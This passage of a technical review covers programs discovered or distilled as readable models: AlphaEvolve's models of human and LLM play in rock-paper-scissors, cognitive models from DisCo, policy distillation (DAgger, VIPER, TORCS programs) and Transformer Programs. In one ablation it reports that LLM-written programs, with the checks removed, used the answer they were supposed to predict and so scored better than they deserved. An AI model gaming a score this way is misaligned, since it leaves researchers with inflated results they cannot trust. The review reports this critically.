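| LLM-SR | 3 | 3 |
| PySR | 1 | 1 |

### Programs that predict players' moves

A program can also serve as a theory of behaviour. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to model how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The players faced 15 simple bots with patterns they could learn and exploit, whereas against a random opponent no strategy is better than any other.

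The human data came from an earlier experiment with 411 people, who made 129,087 choices in games of up to 300 rounds against bots. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B play the same bots, with 90,000 choices each. AlphaEvolve then searched for a separate Python program to predict each kind of player. Each program takes the latest moves and result, updates its memory, and gives a probability for each possible next move. It has at most ten adjustable numbers, which an optimiser fits to the data.

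A program scores well if it gives high probability to the moves that players made in games held back from the search. Random guessing scores one third. AlphaEvolve's programs predicted every kind of player better than a standard type of model from behavioural economics. They matched a recurrent neural network, which also has a memory, at predicting people and GPT OSS 120B, and beat it at predicting the other three models.

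All the programs learn which moves have paid off, and all keep some record of the opponent. The records differ in size:

| Player | Numbers in the record | What they track |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | 3 | how often the opponent plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 9 | which move tends to follow the opponent's last one |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 | which move tends to follow the opponent's last two |

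If a bot cycles through rock, paper and scissors, it plays each a third of the time, so a player can't predict its next move from overall frequencies but can from a record of which move follows which. The difference between these two kinds of record could explain why both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people and spotted patterns sooner. But most people played only one game, so the human program describes average behaviour, and an expert might keep a more detailed record.

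### Reading the simplest good program

For each kind of player, AlphaEvolve found many programs that predicted about equally well but varied greatly in complexity. Wang and colleagues read the simplest of those within 0.005 of the best score, and the table shows these programs rather than the highest-scoring ones. Any extra mechanisms in the more complex programs made almost no difference to their predictions, so the data gave little evidence for them.

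They measured simplicity by Halstead effort, an estimate of how hard a piece of code is to understand. Let η₁ be the number of different operators in the code, such as + and ×, and N₁ the total number of times they appear. Let η₂ and N₂ be the same counts for operands, meaning variables and constants. Then

effort = (η₁/2) × (N₂/η₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂).

The formula a × √t has two operators and two operands, each used once, so its effort is 1 × 1 × 4 × 2 = 8. The straight line from the same example has an effort of 11.6, and the nine-node formula has an effort of 47.4.

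The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a more common way to balance fit and simplicity. For a model with k fitted numbers, n data points and likelihood L (the probability it gives to the observed data),

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

and lower is better. If the errors follow a bell curve, the second term becomes n ln(mean squared error), apart from a constant that is the same for every model. The BIC is then −30.1 for the square root, −28.0 for the straight line and −27.5 for the nine-node formula, so it also favours the square root. Wang and colleagues did not use it because their programs all had the same number of data points and fitted numbers. The penalty would have been equal for a three-line program and a hundred-line one.

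Halstead effort has a different weakness. It ignores what the names in a program mean, so replacing every variable name with a meaningless code would not change the score.

### Models of planning, learning and memory

The rock-paper-scissors study built on 2025 work by Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues, who adapted FunSearch to model human and animal behaviour and selected programs mainly for accuracy. GeCCo, another system from 2025, has a language model write cognitive models from a description of the task. Wang and colleagues report that such systems have matched the accuracy of neural networks.

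In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) argue that accuracy isn't enough. Their system, DisCo, rejects programs that break basic rules, such as by using a participant's answer to predict that same answer. It also prompts the language model to remove fitted numbers that duplicate one another or hardly vary between people. The table shows BIC on new participants, averaged over five runs for DisCo.

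| Task | Participants in dataset | Standard model | DisCo, starting from a standard model | DisCo, starting from a minimal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 548 | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning | 386 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Memory | 1,358 | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

Kwon and colleagues then removed both the rule checks and the clean-up step on the planning task. In one version, the average BIC improved from 221.2 to 158.4, but about 18% of the programs the search accepted gave random results and 2.5% used the answer they were supposed to predict, so the better scores were probably partly artificial. GeCCo, which does not separate the language model's code from the calculation of the score, produced a valid final model in only three of five runs on each task, while DisCo did so in all five.

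### Programs that interpret satellite images

Mall, Phoo and colleagues (2025), in *DiSciPLE*, evolved programs that estimate population density, poverty and plant biomass from satellite images and other data about a location. The programs call a neural network to find things such as highways and residential buildings, then combine the results with ordinary calculations. The lower the error, the better:

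| Task | DiSciPLE, familiar regions | Best neural network, familiar regions | DiSciPLE, new regions | Best neural network, new regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density (log scale) | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Poverty | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| Biomass | 24.8 | 21.2 | 31.1 | 35.3 |

DiSciPLE trained on at most 4,000 examples per task, so the comparison does not show what neural networks could do with more data. A doctoral student who studies biomass also wrote a program for the biomass task, but after an hour and a half its error in familiar regions was still 37.7.

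The search depended on giving the language model names and descriptions that explained what the available functions did. When Mall and colleagues made the names meaningless and removed the descriptions, the error for population density rose from 0.26 to 0.84, which is worse than predicting the average everywhere. What the model had already learned about cities and roads probably helped the search too.

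### Why a good fit can have the wrong mechanism

Data cannot distinguish two causes that always change together. In three of the problems that Peng and colleagues studied, temperature rose in exact proportion to how far a material had stretched, so either quantity could replace the other in a formula without changing its predictions. On one of these problems, AgenticEvolve produced a formula with almost no error but the wrong structure.

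A formula can also gain accuracy from features that do not exist in nature. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested 14 language models on 118 problems from current research. They scored each proposed law on its fit to new data and on whether it obeyed known scientific constraints. When two models' laws for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid only 53.6% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% expected by chance. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

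Variable names can mislead readers even when the code is correct. The human rock-paper-scissors program has a number called `stickiness_bias`, which Wang and colleagues describe as a tendency to repeat one's last move. But the published code applies it to the move before that. The three numbers in `opponent_choice_history` can also have different meanings. After each round, the program calculates

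new record = (1 − r) × old record + r × latest move,

where r depends on a fitted number and the result of the round. If r is close to 0, the record holds long-run frequencies. If r is close to 1, it holds little more than the opponent's last move. The program also uses this record to look up which moves have paid off, so with a high r it could learn to beat a simple cycle after all. The size of the record alone therefore doesn't show how well people track their opponents. Wang and colleagues themselves present the programs as hypotheses and do not claim that they show how players really decide.

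### Experiments that would separate the candidates

The most useful new data come from situations where the candidate theories make different predictions. For the stretched material, an experimenter could hold the stretch constant and change only the temperature. For population density, researchers could follow similar areas before and after a highway opens in some of them. A program that uses highways as an input predicts an immediate change in population, but the real population might change slowly or not at all.

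DisCo's model of learning suggests another test. Participants chose repeatedly among three options, one of which paid off 80% of the time and the others 20%. The best option changed every 15 rounds. The standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad surprises. DisCo's model instead has them gradually forget the value of options they haven't chosen. Suppose an option starts with a value of 0.5 and loses a fifth of it each round. After five unchosen rounds its value is 0.16, and after ten it is 0.05. In the standard model it stays at 0.5. DisCo's model therefore predicts that the longer people have ignored an option, the longer they will take to return to it once it becomes the best. An experimenter could vary how long the option goes unchosen while keeping everything else the same.

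For rock-paper-scissors, a new bot could repeat the cycle rock, rock, paper, rock, scissors, paper, paper, scissors, scissors. It plays each move equally often and follows each with rock, paper and scissors equally often, but its last two moves always determine the next one. Of the opponent records in the table, only the one in GPT 5.1's program could capture this pattern directly. The other programs might still learn part of it from their own previous moves, so the experimenters should first run every program against the bot. They could then compare the predicted win rates with those of real players.

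Huang and colleagues tested whether language models can choose useful experiments themselves. They changed published laws, hid the new versions in simulators, and let the models decide which measurements to take. On a scale where 50 means finding the published form and 100 means finding the complete hidden law, GPT-6 averaged 72.5. The other 13 models averaged between 33.5 and 58.7.

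## Can an agent's behaviour be written as a readable program?

The rock-paper-scissors programs predict what players will do. A program can also make the decisions itself, such as how to steer a car or which job a factory should start next. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The aim is to find the policy with the highest total reward.

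Most learned policies are neural networks. Training repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that raises the reward, which works because a small change in a weight usually has a small effect on the network's behaviour. Programs have no such direction, because there is nothing halfway between "turn left" and "turn right", and moving the threshold in an if-statement has no effect until it passes the value being tested, which reverses the decision. Many researchers therefore train a neural network first and then look for a program that imitates it, a method called distillation.

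### Copying an expert

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of distillation. Researchers record the states the expert visits and the actions it takes, then train a student, such as a decision tree, to predict the action from the state. The difficulty is that the student's own actions determine which states it sees next.

Suppose an expert always keeps a car in the centre of its lane, so every recorded example comes from there. In the centre, the student picks the wrong action 1% of the time. Its first mistake moves the car off-centre, where the student has no examples, so suppose it acts wrongly at every remaining step. The chance that step t is wrong is then 1 − 0.99^t. The table compares the sum of these chances with the sum for a student that recovers immediately.

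| Length of drive | Expected wrong steps, no recovery | Expected wrong steps, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 steps | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 steps | 37.2 | 1.0 |

Without recovery, doubling the drive from 10 to 20 steps almost quadruples the mistakes. In general, a student with error rate ε on the expert's states can incur an extra cost of up to T²ε over T steps, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain. Their solution is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

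1. Train a student on a record of the expert's actions.
2. Let the student act, and have the expert label each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new student.
4. Repeat, then keep the student that performs best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because the human expert's laps were all similar and never showed how to recover. The student trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., cloned players often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The students in both games were linear models of image features, but DAgger also works with other kinds of student.

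### Weighting the costly mistakes

DAgger gives every disagreement with the expert equal weight, although some barely affect the reward. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains decision trees and focuses on the states where a mistake could lose the most reward. VIPER takes the expert's estimates of the total future reward after each possible action, and weights each state by the estimate for the expert's choice minus the estimate for the worst action.

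In the video game Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball. The estimates might look like this:

| State | Up | Stay | Down | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far away | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Ball about to arrive | 0.90 | −0.40 | −0.60 | 1.50 |

VIPER would draw the second state 75 times as often as the first when it samples training data for the tree. It then fits the tree to this sample with CART, a greedy method for learning decision trees.

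On Atari Pong, with the game described by seven numbers instead of images, the smallest VIPER tree that played perfectly had 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. A person can trace a single decision through one of these trees, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees lack simulatability. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned slightly less reward than the network, 4,014 against 4,189.

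### Proving what a policy will do

Bastani and colleagues cared more about verifying a policy than reading it. In a simplified Pong, where the ball bounces off three walls and the player guards the fourth side, VIPER produced a 31-node decision tree that played perfectly in tests. To check whether it could ever lose, they translated the tree and the ball's motion into logical formulas. They had Z3, an automated theorem prover, search for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and fails to return there within 40 steps. If no such ball exists, the same argument applies after each return, so the player never loses.

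Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The tree chose a clearly bad action in one group of states, so the researchers added a test at the top to correct it. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also solved the problem. Each check took less than five seconds. The original network did not fail in this case, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed in others.

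Their other proofs covered less:

| Task | Property proved | Limits of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Move a cart while balancing a pole on it | The pole stays close to upright | First ten steps only, with simplified equations of motion |
| Balance a pole on a cart | The system settles at its target | Only from nearby starting states, with approximate equations |
| Atari Pong | Small changes in the readings do not change the action | Five game states, with no guarantee of winning |

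For the second task, neither the neural expert nor the tree distilled from it was stable, although both had perfect scores. The researchers therefore had to distil a new tree from a conventional engineering controller. They had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree for that game never loses. A proof about an agent's behaviour needs a model of its environment as well as a readable policy, and is only as reliable as that model.

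### A program that drives a racing car

VIPER's Pong trees choose from a fixed list of actions. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) used a language whose programs can also calculate with past sensor readings. `peek` retrieves a reading, and `fold` combines several, for example by adding them. The user supplies a sketch, a template that limits the search to programs of a certain form.

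For the car-racing simulator TORCS, the sketch allowed if-then-else choices between PID controllers. These are standard engineering formulas that push a quantity towards a target, using the current gap, the sum of recent gaps and the latest change. One learned program sets a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the centre of the track and 0.40 otherwise, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then calculates

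acceleration = 3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed).

If the engine speed has been steady at 0.42, the result is about 0.08 when the car is in the centre and −0.08 elsewhere, so the car speeds up only in the centre. The program uses two of the 29 sensors.

The search starts with a trained neural network. It generates short programs that fit the sketch and adjusts their numbers to imitate the network, using Bayesian optimisation, which estimates from past trials which values to try next. The best program then drives around the track while the search records the action the network would have taken in each state, as in DAgger. The search then looks for a similar program that matches the network better, and stops when the reward no longer improves.

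| Method | Lap time, easier track | Lap time, harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program, full method | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program without if-statements | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Program search without the network | 2:07 | no finisher in 12 hours |
| Program search without new states | no finisher in 12 hours | no finisher in 12 hours |

The programs were slower than the network but steered more smoothly and coped better with faults. When both of the sensors the program relied on failed half the time, it drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres.

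Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine-speed readings barely change over a few steps, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49. They also proved that the command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03, but this is of little use because the simulator already cuts off extreme values. Neither result shows that the car will stay on the track.

### Searching a map of programs

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEAPS, a system that does not need a neural expert. LEAPS writes programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The programming language has loops, if-statements, five actions and five tests of the robot's immediate surroundings, such as whether the way ahead is clear.

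LEAPS first generates 50,000 random programs, without reference to any task. It uses most of them to train one network that converts a program into a list of numbers and another that converts the numbers back into a program. Training rewards the networks for reproducing the original program's text, reproducing its actions, and making those actions predictable from the numbers. The last two rewards help give similar numbers to programs that look different but do the same thing, such as `move move` and `repeat(2): move`.

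To solve a task, LEAPS samples points on the map, converts them to programs, runs the programs and concentrates its next samples around the points whose programs got the highest rewards. Nearby points tend to produce programs that behave similarly, so the search can improve gradually.

### Scheduling in four levels

Factories often schedule work with simple rules, such as starting with the job whose next operation is shortest. ProRL, which Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, developed, learns when to switch between five such rules. This is one of its programs:

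1. If 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0, choose the job with the most work remaining.
2. Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST > 0, choose the job with the fewest operations remaining.
3. Otherwise, choose the job with the shortest next operation.

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. Three other measures describe unevenness: LD for the load across machines, JD for the remaining work across jobs, and ST for the remaining time across operations. ProRL needs no neural expert. It makes random changes to a program's structure, uses Bayesian optimisation to set the numbers in each new version, and keeps the best version.

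The next table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones.

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Network that picks rules | ProRL, 100 trials | ProRL, 10,000 trials | Conventional solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 15 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

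With the same 10,000 trials, ProRL beat the network that picks rules and took about a third of the training time. Some neural methods that build whole schedules did better on the smaller problems. On the 15 × 15 set, the best of them was 6.5% above the best known schedules. ProRL trained separately on each problem, so these figures do not show how well a finished program would schedule a new set of jobs.

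Hu and colleagues limited programs to a depth of four because large ones are hard to understand. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the possible loss from using a program shrinks exponentially as the depth limit rises, so the limit may reduce performance. Even within this limit, a full program has 15 conditions with six numbers each, or 90 numbers in total. The short program above can also be hard to predict. If LD = 0.5, AM = 0.3, AO = 0.6, JD = 0.5 and ST = 0.8, the first sum is −0.03 and the second is 0.26, so the program prioritises jobs with few operations left. If ST falls to 0.7, the first sum rises to 0.16 and the program prioritises jobs with a lot of work left. Hu and colleagues did not test whether schedulers can follow such programs.

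### Measuring readability without readers

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for automatic substitutes for testing people on every policy, which would be expensive. They distilled existing neural experts into about 40,000 simpler policies of four types: linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose tests use weighted sums, and small neural networks. DAgger was more effective than behaviour cloning on both groups of tasks where they compared the two.

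They then "unfolded" each policy into plain Python, with every calculation written out in order. They used the time the code takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of tracing one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Without unfolding, a call such as `policy.predict(s)` is the same length whether it runs three calculations or three thousand, and policies of the same type got almost the same scores regardless of their size.

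No single type of policy was best on every task. A small network had the best balance of reward and readability for landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree had the best balance for Pong. None of the policies reached the target score in Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 numbers describing each state. About 35,000 of the policies were for simple control tasks and only about 400 were for Atari games, so there is much less evidence about the harder problems.

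Kohler and colleagues found that trees ran faster than networks, in line with earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand. That agreement concerns broad types of model, and the researchers did not ask anyone to read these particular policies. A computer multiplies by 30.830 about as easily as it checks whether a number is above 30, but a person finds the multiplication harder. Renaming `s[0]` to `position` makes code easier to follow but increases its size in bytes, so judged by size it would look less readable. Neither speed nor size reflects whether the inputs mean anything to the reader, or whether someone who understands each action can predict where a long series of them will lead. Loops also make programs harder to measure, because the length of the unfolded code can change from one step to the next.

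### Do programs cope better with new situations?

Researchers often argue that programs generalise better than networks to conditions unlike those in training. In TORCS, Verma and colleagues' programs completed laps on four unfamiliar tracks, while the networks crashed on all of them. LEAPS programs written for small grids could solve some of the same tasks on grids of 100 × 100 squares, where the networks failed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, repeated these experiments with changes to the networks' training.

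Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the TORCS programs succeeded on new tracks because they drove slowly. The original reward was forward speed minus penalties for sideways movement and for distance from the centre of the track. The researchers halved the reward for forward speed and left the penalties unchanged, which made the networks drive more cautiously.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
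|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:02 | 0:54 | 1:17 | – |
| G-Track-2 | 1:41 | crashed | 1:48 | 76% |
| E-Road | 1:52 | crashed | 1:54 | 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:39 | 1:50 | 2:24 | – |
| Alpine 2 | 3:17 | crashed | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:20 | crashed | 2:46 | 100% |

The percentages include only networks that learned to complete their training track, which were 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. An engineer could easily discard the others after a test lap. But about a quarter of the networks that completed G-Track-1 failed on G-Track-2, and a lap of the training track would not have revealed which ones.

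In the Karel experiments, the programs could test only the robot's immediate surroundings, while one of the original networks saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view, plus its own last action. The extra input matters because the surroundings can look identical on the way up a staircase and on the way down. A program does not need it, since its current line of code already records what it was doing. These are the average scores on the large grids, where 1 is perfect:

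| Task | LEAPS program | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with the local view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

A network that sees only the part of the maze near it can learn a strategy such as following the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. The programs' apparent advantage on these tasks therefore came largely from their restricted inputs, which researchers can also give to a network.

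A third experiment, on leaving a tight parking space, had less clear results. Two of 30 programs succeeded from all 100 test positions, and none of the 15 networks did. But the networks succeeded slightly more often on average, in 18% of attempts against 16%. With the wider gaps used in training, the networks had succeeded in 86% of attempts and the programs in 26%, so the networks' success rate fell much more.

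Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that programs should have an advantage on tasks that need data structures such as queues, which networks struggle to learn. They tested this with mazes that have few walls to follow. FunSearch, the system that improves programs with a language model, wrote breadth-first search, a standard route-finding algorithm that solved every test maze. A network with a memory averaged about 0.1 out of 1, even on mazes of the size it had trained on. However, the published program reads the positions of the goal and every wall, although the task is supposed to limit the agent to nearby squares. The language model had also probably seen breadth-first search many times, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of writing a policy as a program.

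Newer systems tackle harder control problems. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes the structure of a policy for continuous control, such as moving simulated robots, and a numerical optimiser tunes it. *EliteTable* (2026) improves policies by revising their source code, but it calls for a matched comparison with neural training that it does not include. *Pixel Code Policy* (2026) compares programs and neural policies on 50 simulated robot tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each task. The programs had the highest overall success rate. They did better than π0.5, a neural policy for controlling robots, on 28 tasks, equally well on four and worse on 18. These results show that programs can do well when demonstrations are scarce, but not whether they would keep their lead if the neural policies had more data.

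## Can a neural network be trained so that it converts into a program?

A program distilled from a neural network only imitates it, and the two can disagree in situations that nobody has tested. Some researchers avoid this by restricting the network before training so that each part can only do what a few lines of code could do. After training, they can translate the network directly into a program. Most of this work uses transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models.

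### What a transformer does

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, such as words, letters or digits. For each position in the sequence it keeps a long list of numbers, which at first represents only the token and its place. A series of layers then updates these lists, and each layer has two parts:

- *Attention* moves information between positions. A layer usually has several attention heads. Each head calculates how relevant every position is to every other and copies across a weighted average of their contents.
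- A *feed-forward layer* transforms the information at each position separately.

After the last layer, a classifier turns each list of numbers into an output. Every head and feed-forward layer adds its results to the same lists, so different pieces of information overlap and a reader can't tell what any one number means.

### RASP, a language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. `select` compares values at every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, which corresponds to computing an attention pattern. For each position, `aggregate` then averages the values at the positions paired with it, or copies the value if there is only one. Calculations at a single position correspond to feed-forward layers.

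This program reverses a string:

`flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)`
`reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)`

Positions count from 0, so for the string "hey" the program works like this:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | h | e | y |
| Position to copy from (3 − position − 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | y | e | h |

Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the marked positions. If `select` marks identical letters in "hello", the counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Researchers call this task "histogram". RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

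*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, and *ALTA* (2024) does the same for a related language. Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because researchers already know which algorithm each network runs. However, they are atypical, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they often have more layers than they need. A person also has to write the program before it can be compiled.

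### Training a network that turns into code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, worked in the opposite direction. They trained a restricted transformer on examples and converted the result into Python. Their Transformer Programs became the starting point for later work, and differ from ordinary transformers in three ways:

- *Separate variables.* Each position has a set of named variables instead of one shared list of numbers. Every head and feed-forward layer writes its result to a new variable.
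- *Single choices.* Each ordinary head uses one variable to search with, one to search in and one to copy. A table lists which value to look for in each case. The head copies from the nearest match, or from the start of the sequence if nothing matches.
- *Limited calculations.* Each feed-forward layer reads only two variables, so a table can list its output for every possible input. A second type of head counts matches.

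In one task, the network receives a sequence such as "a1b2b2a" and has to output the number that followed the last letter when it appeared earlier, which here is 1. The learned program has two attention heads. The first copies the previous token into a new variable, so the position that holds "1" also stores the "a" before it. At the final "a", the second head finds a position where that variable is "a" and copies its token, "1". The program was right on every test example.

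Training cannot adjust these all-or-nothing choices gradually, just as it cannot adjust an if-statement, so Friedman and colleagues let the network use a mixture of all the options during training. Each option has a score s, and its share of the mixture is proportional to exp(s / temperature). Suppose three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Share of first option | Share of second | Share of third |
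|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Friedman and colleagues gradually lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01, a process called annealing. They also added random noise to the scores so the network would try different options. At the end, they kept only the highest-scoring option for each choice and wrote the network out as Python.

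### Accuracy and length

They tested the method on seven small tasks, with sequences of up to 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. The table shows the best program for each task. Accuracy is the share of output tokens that were correct, and the line counts exclude code that an automatic clean-up removed.

| Task | Accuracy | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 99.8% | 713 |
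| Count each token (histogram) | 100% | 160 |
| Count the tokens that share each frequency (double histogram) | 98.4% | 423 |
| Sort | 99.8% | 635 |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 666 |
| Check one type of bracket | 99.3% | 892 |
| Check two types of bracket | 99.1% | 733 |

A person can reverse a sequence in two lines of RASP, while the learned program takes 713 lines of Python. The Python is longer partly because it lists every case, but the learned programs also rely on rules of thumb. In one sorting program, a head looks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling the later ones. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to output 1 near the start. The classifier then combines many such pieces of evidence by adding up decimal weights from a table, which isn't included in the line count.

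Ordinary transformers did better than the restricted network on most of these tasks. When Friedman and colleagues raised both the maximum length and the number of different tokens to 16, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the worst case. To find out why, they studied sequence reversal, which they knew a correct program could solve. With random starting weights, training reached only about 24% accuracy. When they set the heads' choices and the feed-forward layer's inputs by hand, two of three runs reached 99.9%. The restricted network could therefore represent the right program, but training from random weights failed to find it.

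Results on real text were closer. The program scored 76.1 out of 100 at finding names of people, places and organisations in news reports, on a measure combining accuracy and completeness, while a small ordinary transformer scored 70.5. On four text classification tasks, the programs came within three points of ordinary transformers or beat them. But on three of the four, a simple model that ignores word order was within about a point of the program, so these tasks hardly test whether a program can use attention well.

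### Checking the programs

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) tries to improve the training with a method that can give weak options a share of exactly zero late in annealing. It also adds a more flexible attention and gives the counting heads information about position. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 91.8% on double histogram and from 76.4% to 80.8% on frequency ranking. But Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4% on double histogram with the original method, so the larger gain may be due to a weak baseline.

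For *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (October 2026), Lee, Oozeer and Quirke trained 2,160 of the original Transformer Programs and found that results on the double histogram task varied greatly with the random starting weights. Their own implementation of the 2025 changes lowered average accuracy on frequency ranking from 81.8% to 65.0%.

They also counted how often the whole answer was right. Their best initial program for adding numbers got 75.1% of tokens right but only 2.7% of complete answers. For frequency ranking, the figures were 82.9% and 16.5%.

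One histogram program got every test sequence right but reported six when given seven 4s. Lee and colleagues read the code and found that it had counted seven correctly but could not output a 7, because no training example had needed one. They added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, which were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven numbers. Changes to the training data and other settings raised the best result for addition to 76.3% of complete answers correct.

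Reading the code was less helpful for frequency ranking. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, a program should answer 4, 3, 1, but one program answered 4, 4, 1. It had correctly counted four 4s. The error came from the classifier's weights:

| Contribution to the second answer | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
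| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

This explains one mistake, but the program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and Lee and colleagues could not work out its overall algorithm.

Annealing caused further problems. At one point in training, a network for addition got 90.5% of complete answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it then got 14.2% right. Later parts of a network can come to depend on a mixture and may stop working when only one option remains.

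### The Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aimed for shorter programs that calculate with numbers instead of looking up categories. In their Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and small arithmetic units usually take two numbers each and return one. The output is a weighted sum of the variables. Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 10 to 0.1, using the annealing method from Adaptive Transformer Programs.

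They then converted each trained network into Python in three steps:

1. They tested whether each head copies from a fixed distance back, or copies the largest or smallest number among the most recent ones.
2. They used symbolic regression to find a short formula for each arithmetic unit.
3. They worked backwards from the output and kept only the parts that affected it.

One network learned whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, which is their parity. Write a for the current bit and b for the previous one. The extracted code amounts to

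V = 3.57 × (a − 0.41) × (b − 0.41) − 0.61
y = −0.56 × V + 0.17 × a + 0.17 × b.

Multiplying this out and rounding the coefficients gives y = a + b − 2ab, which is correct in all four cases:

| a | b | a + b − 2ab | Extracted code, before simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | −0.01 |

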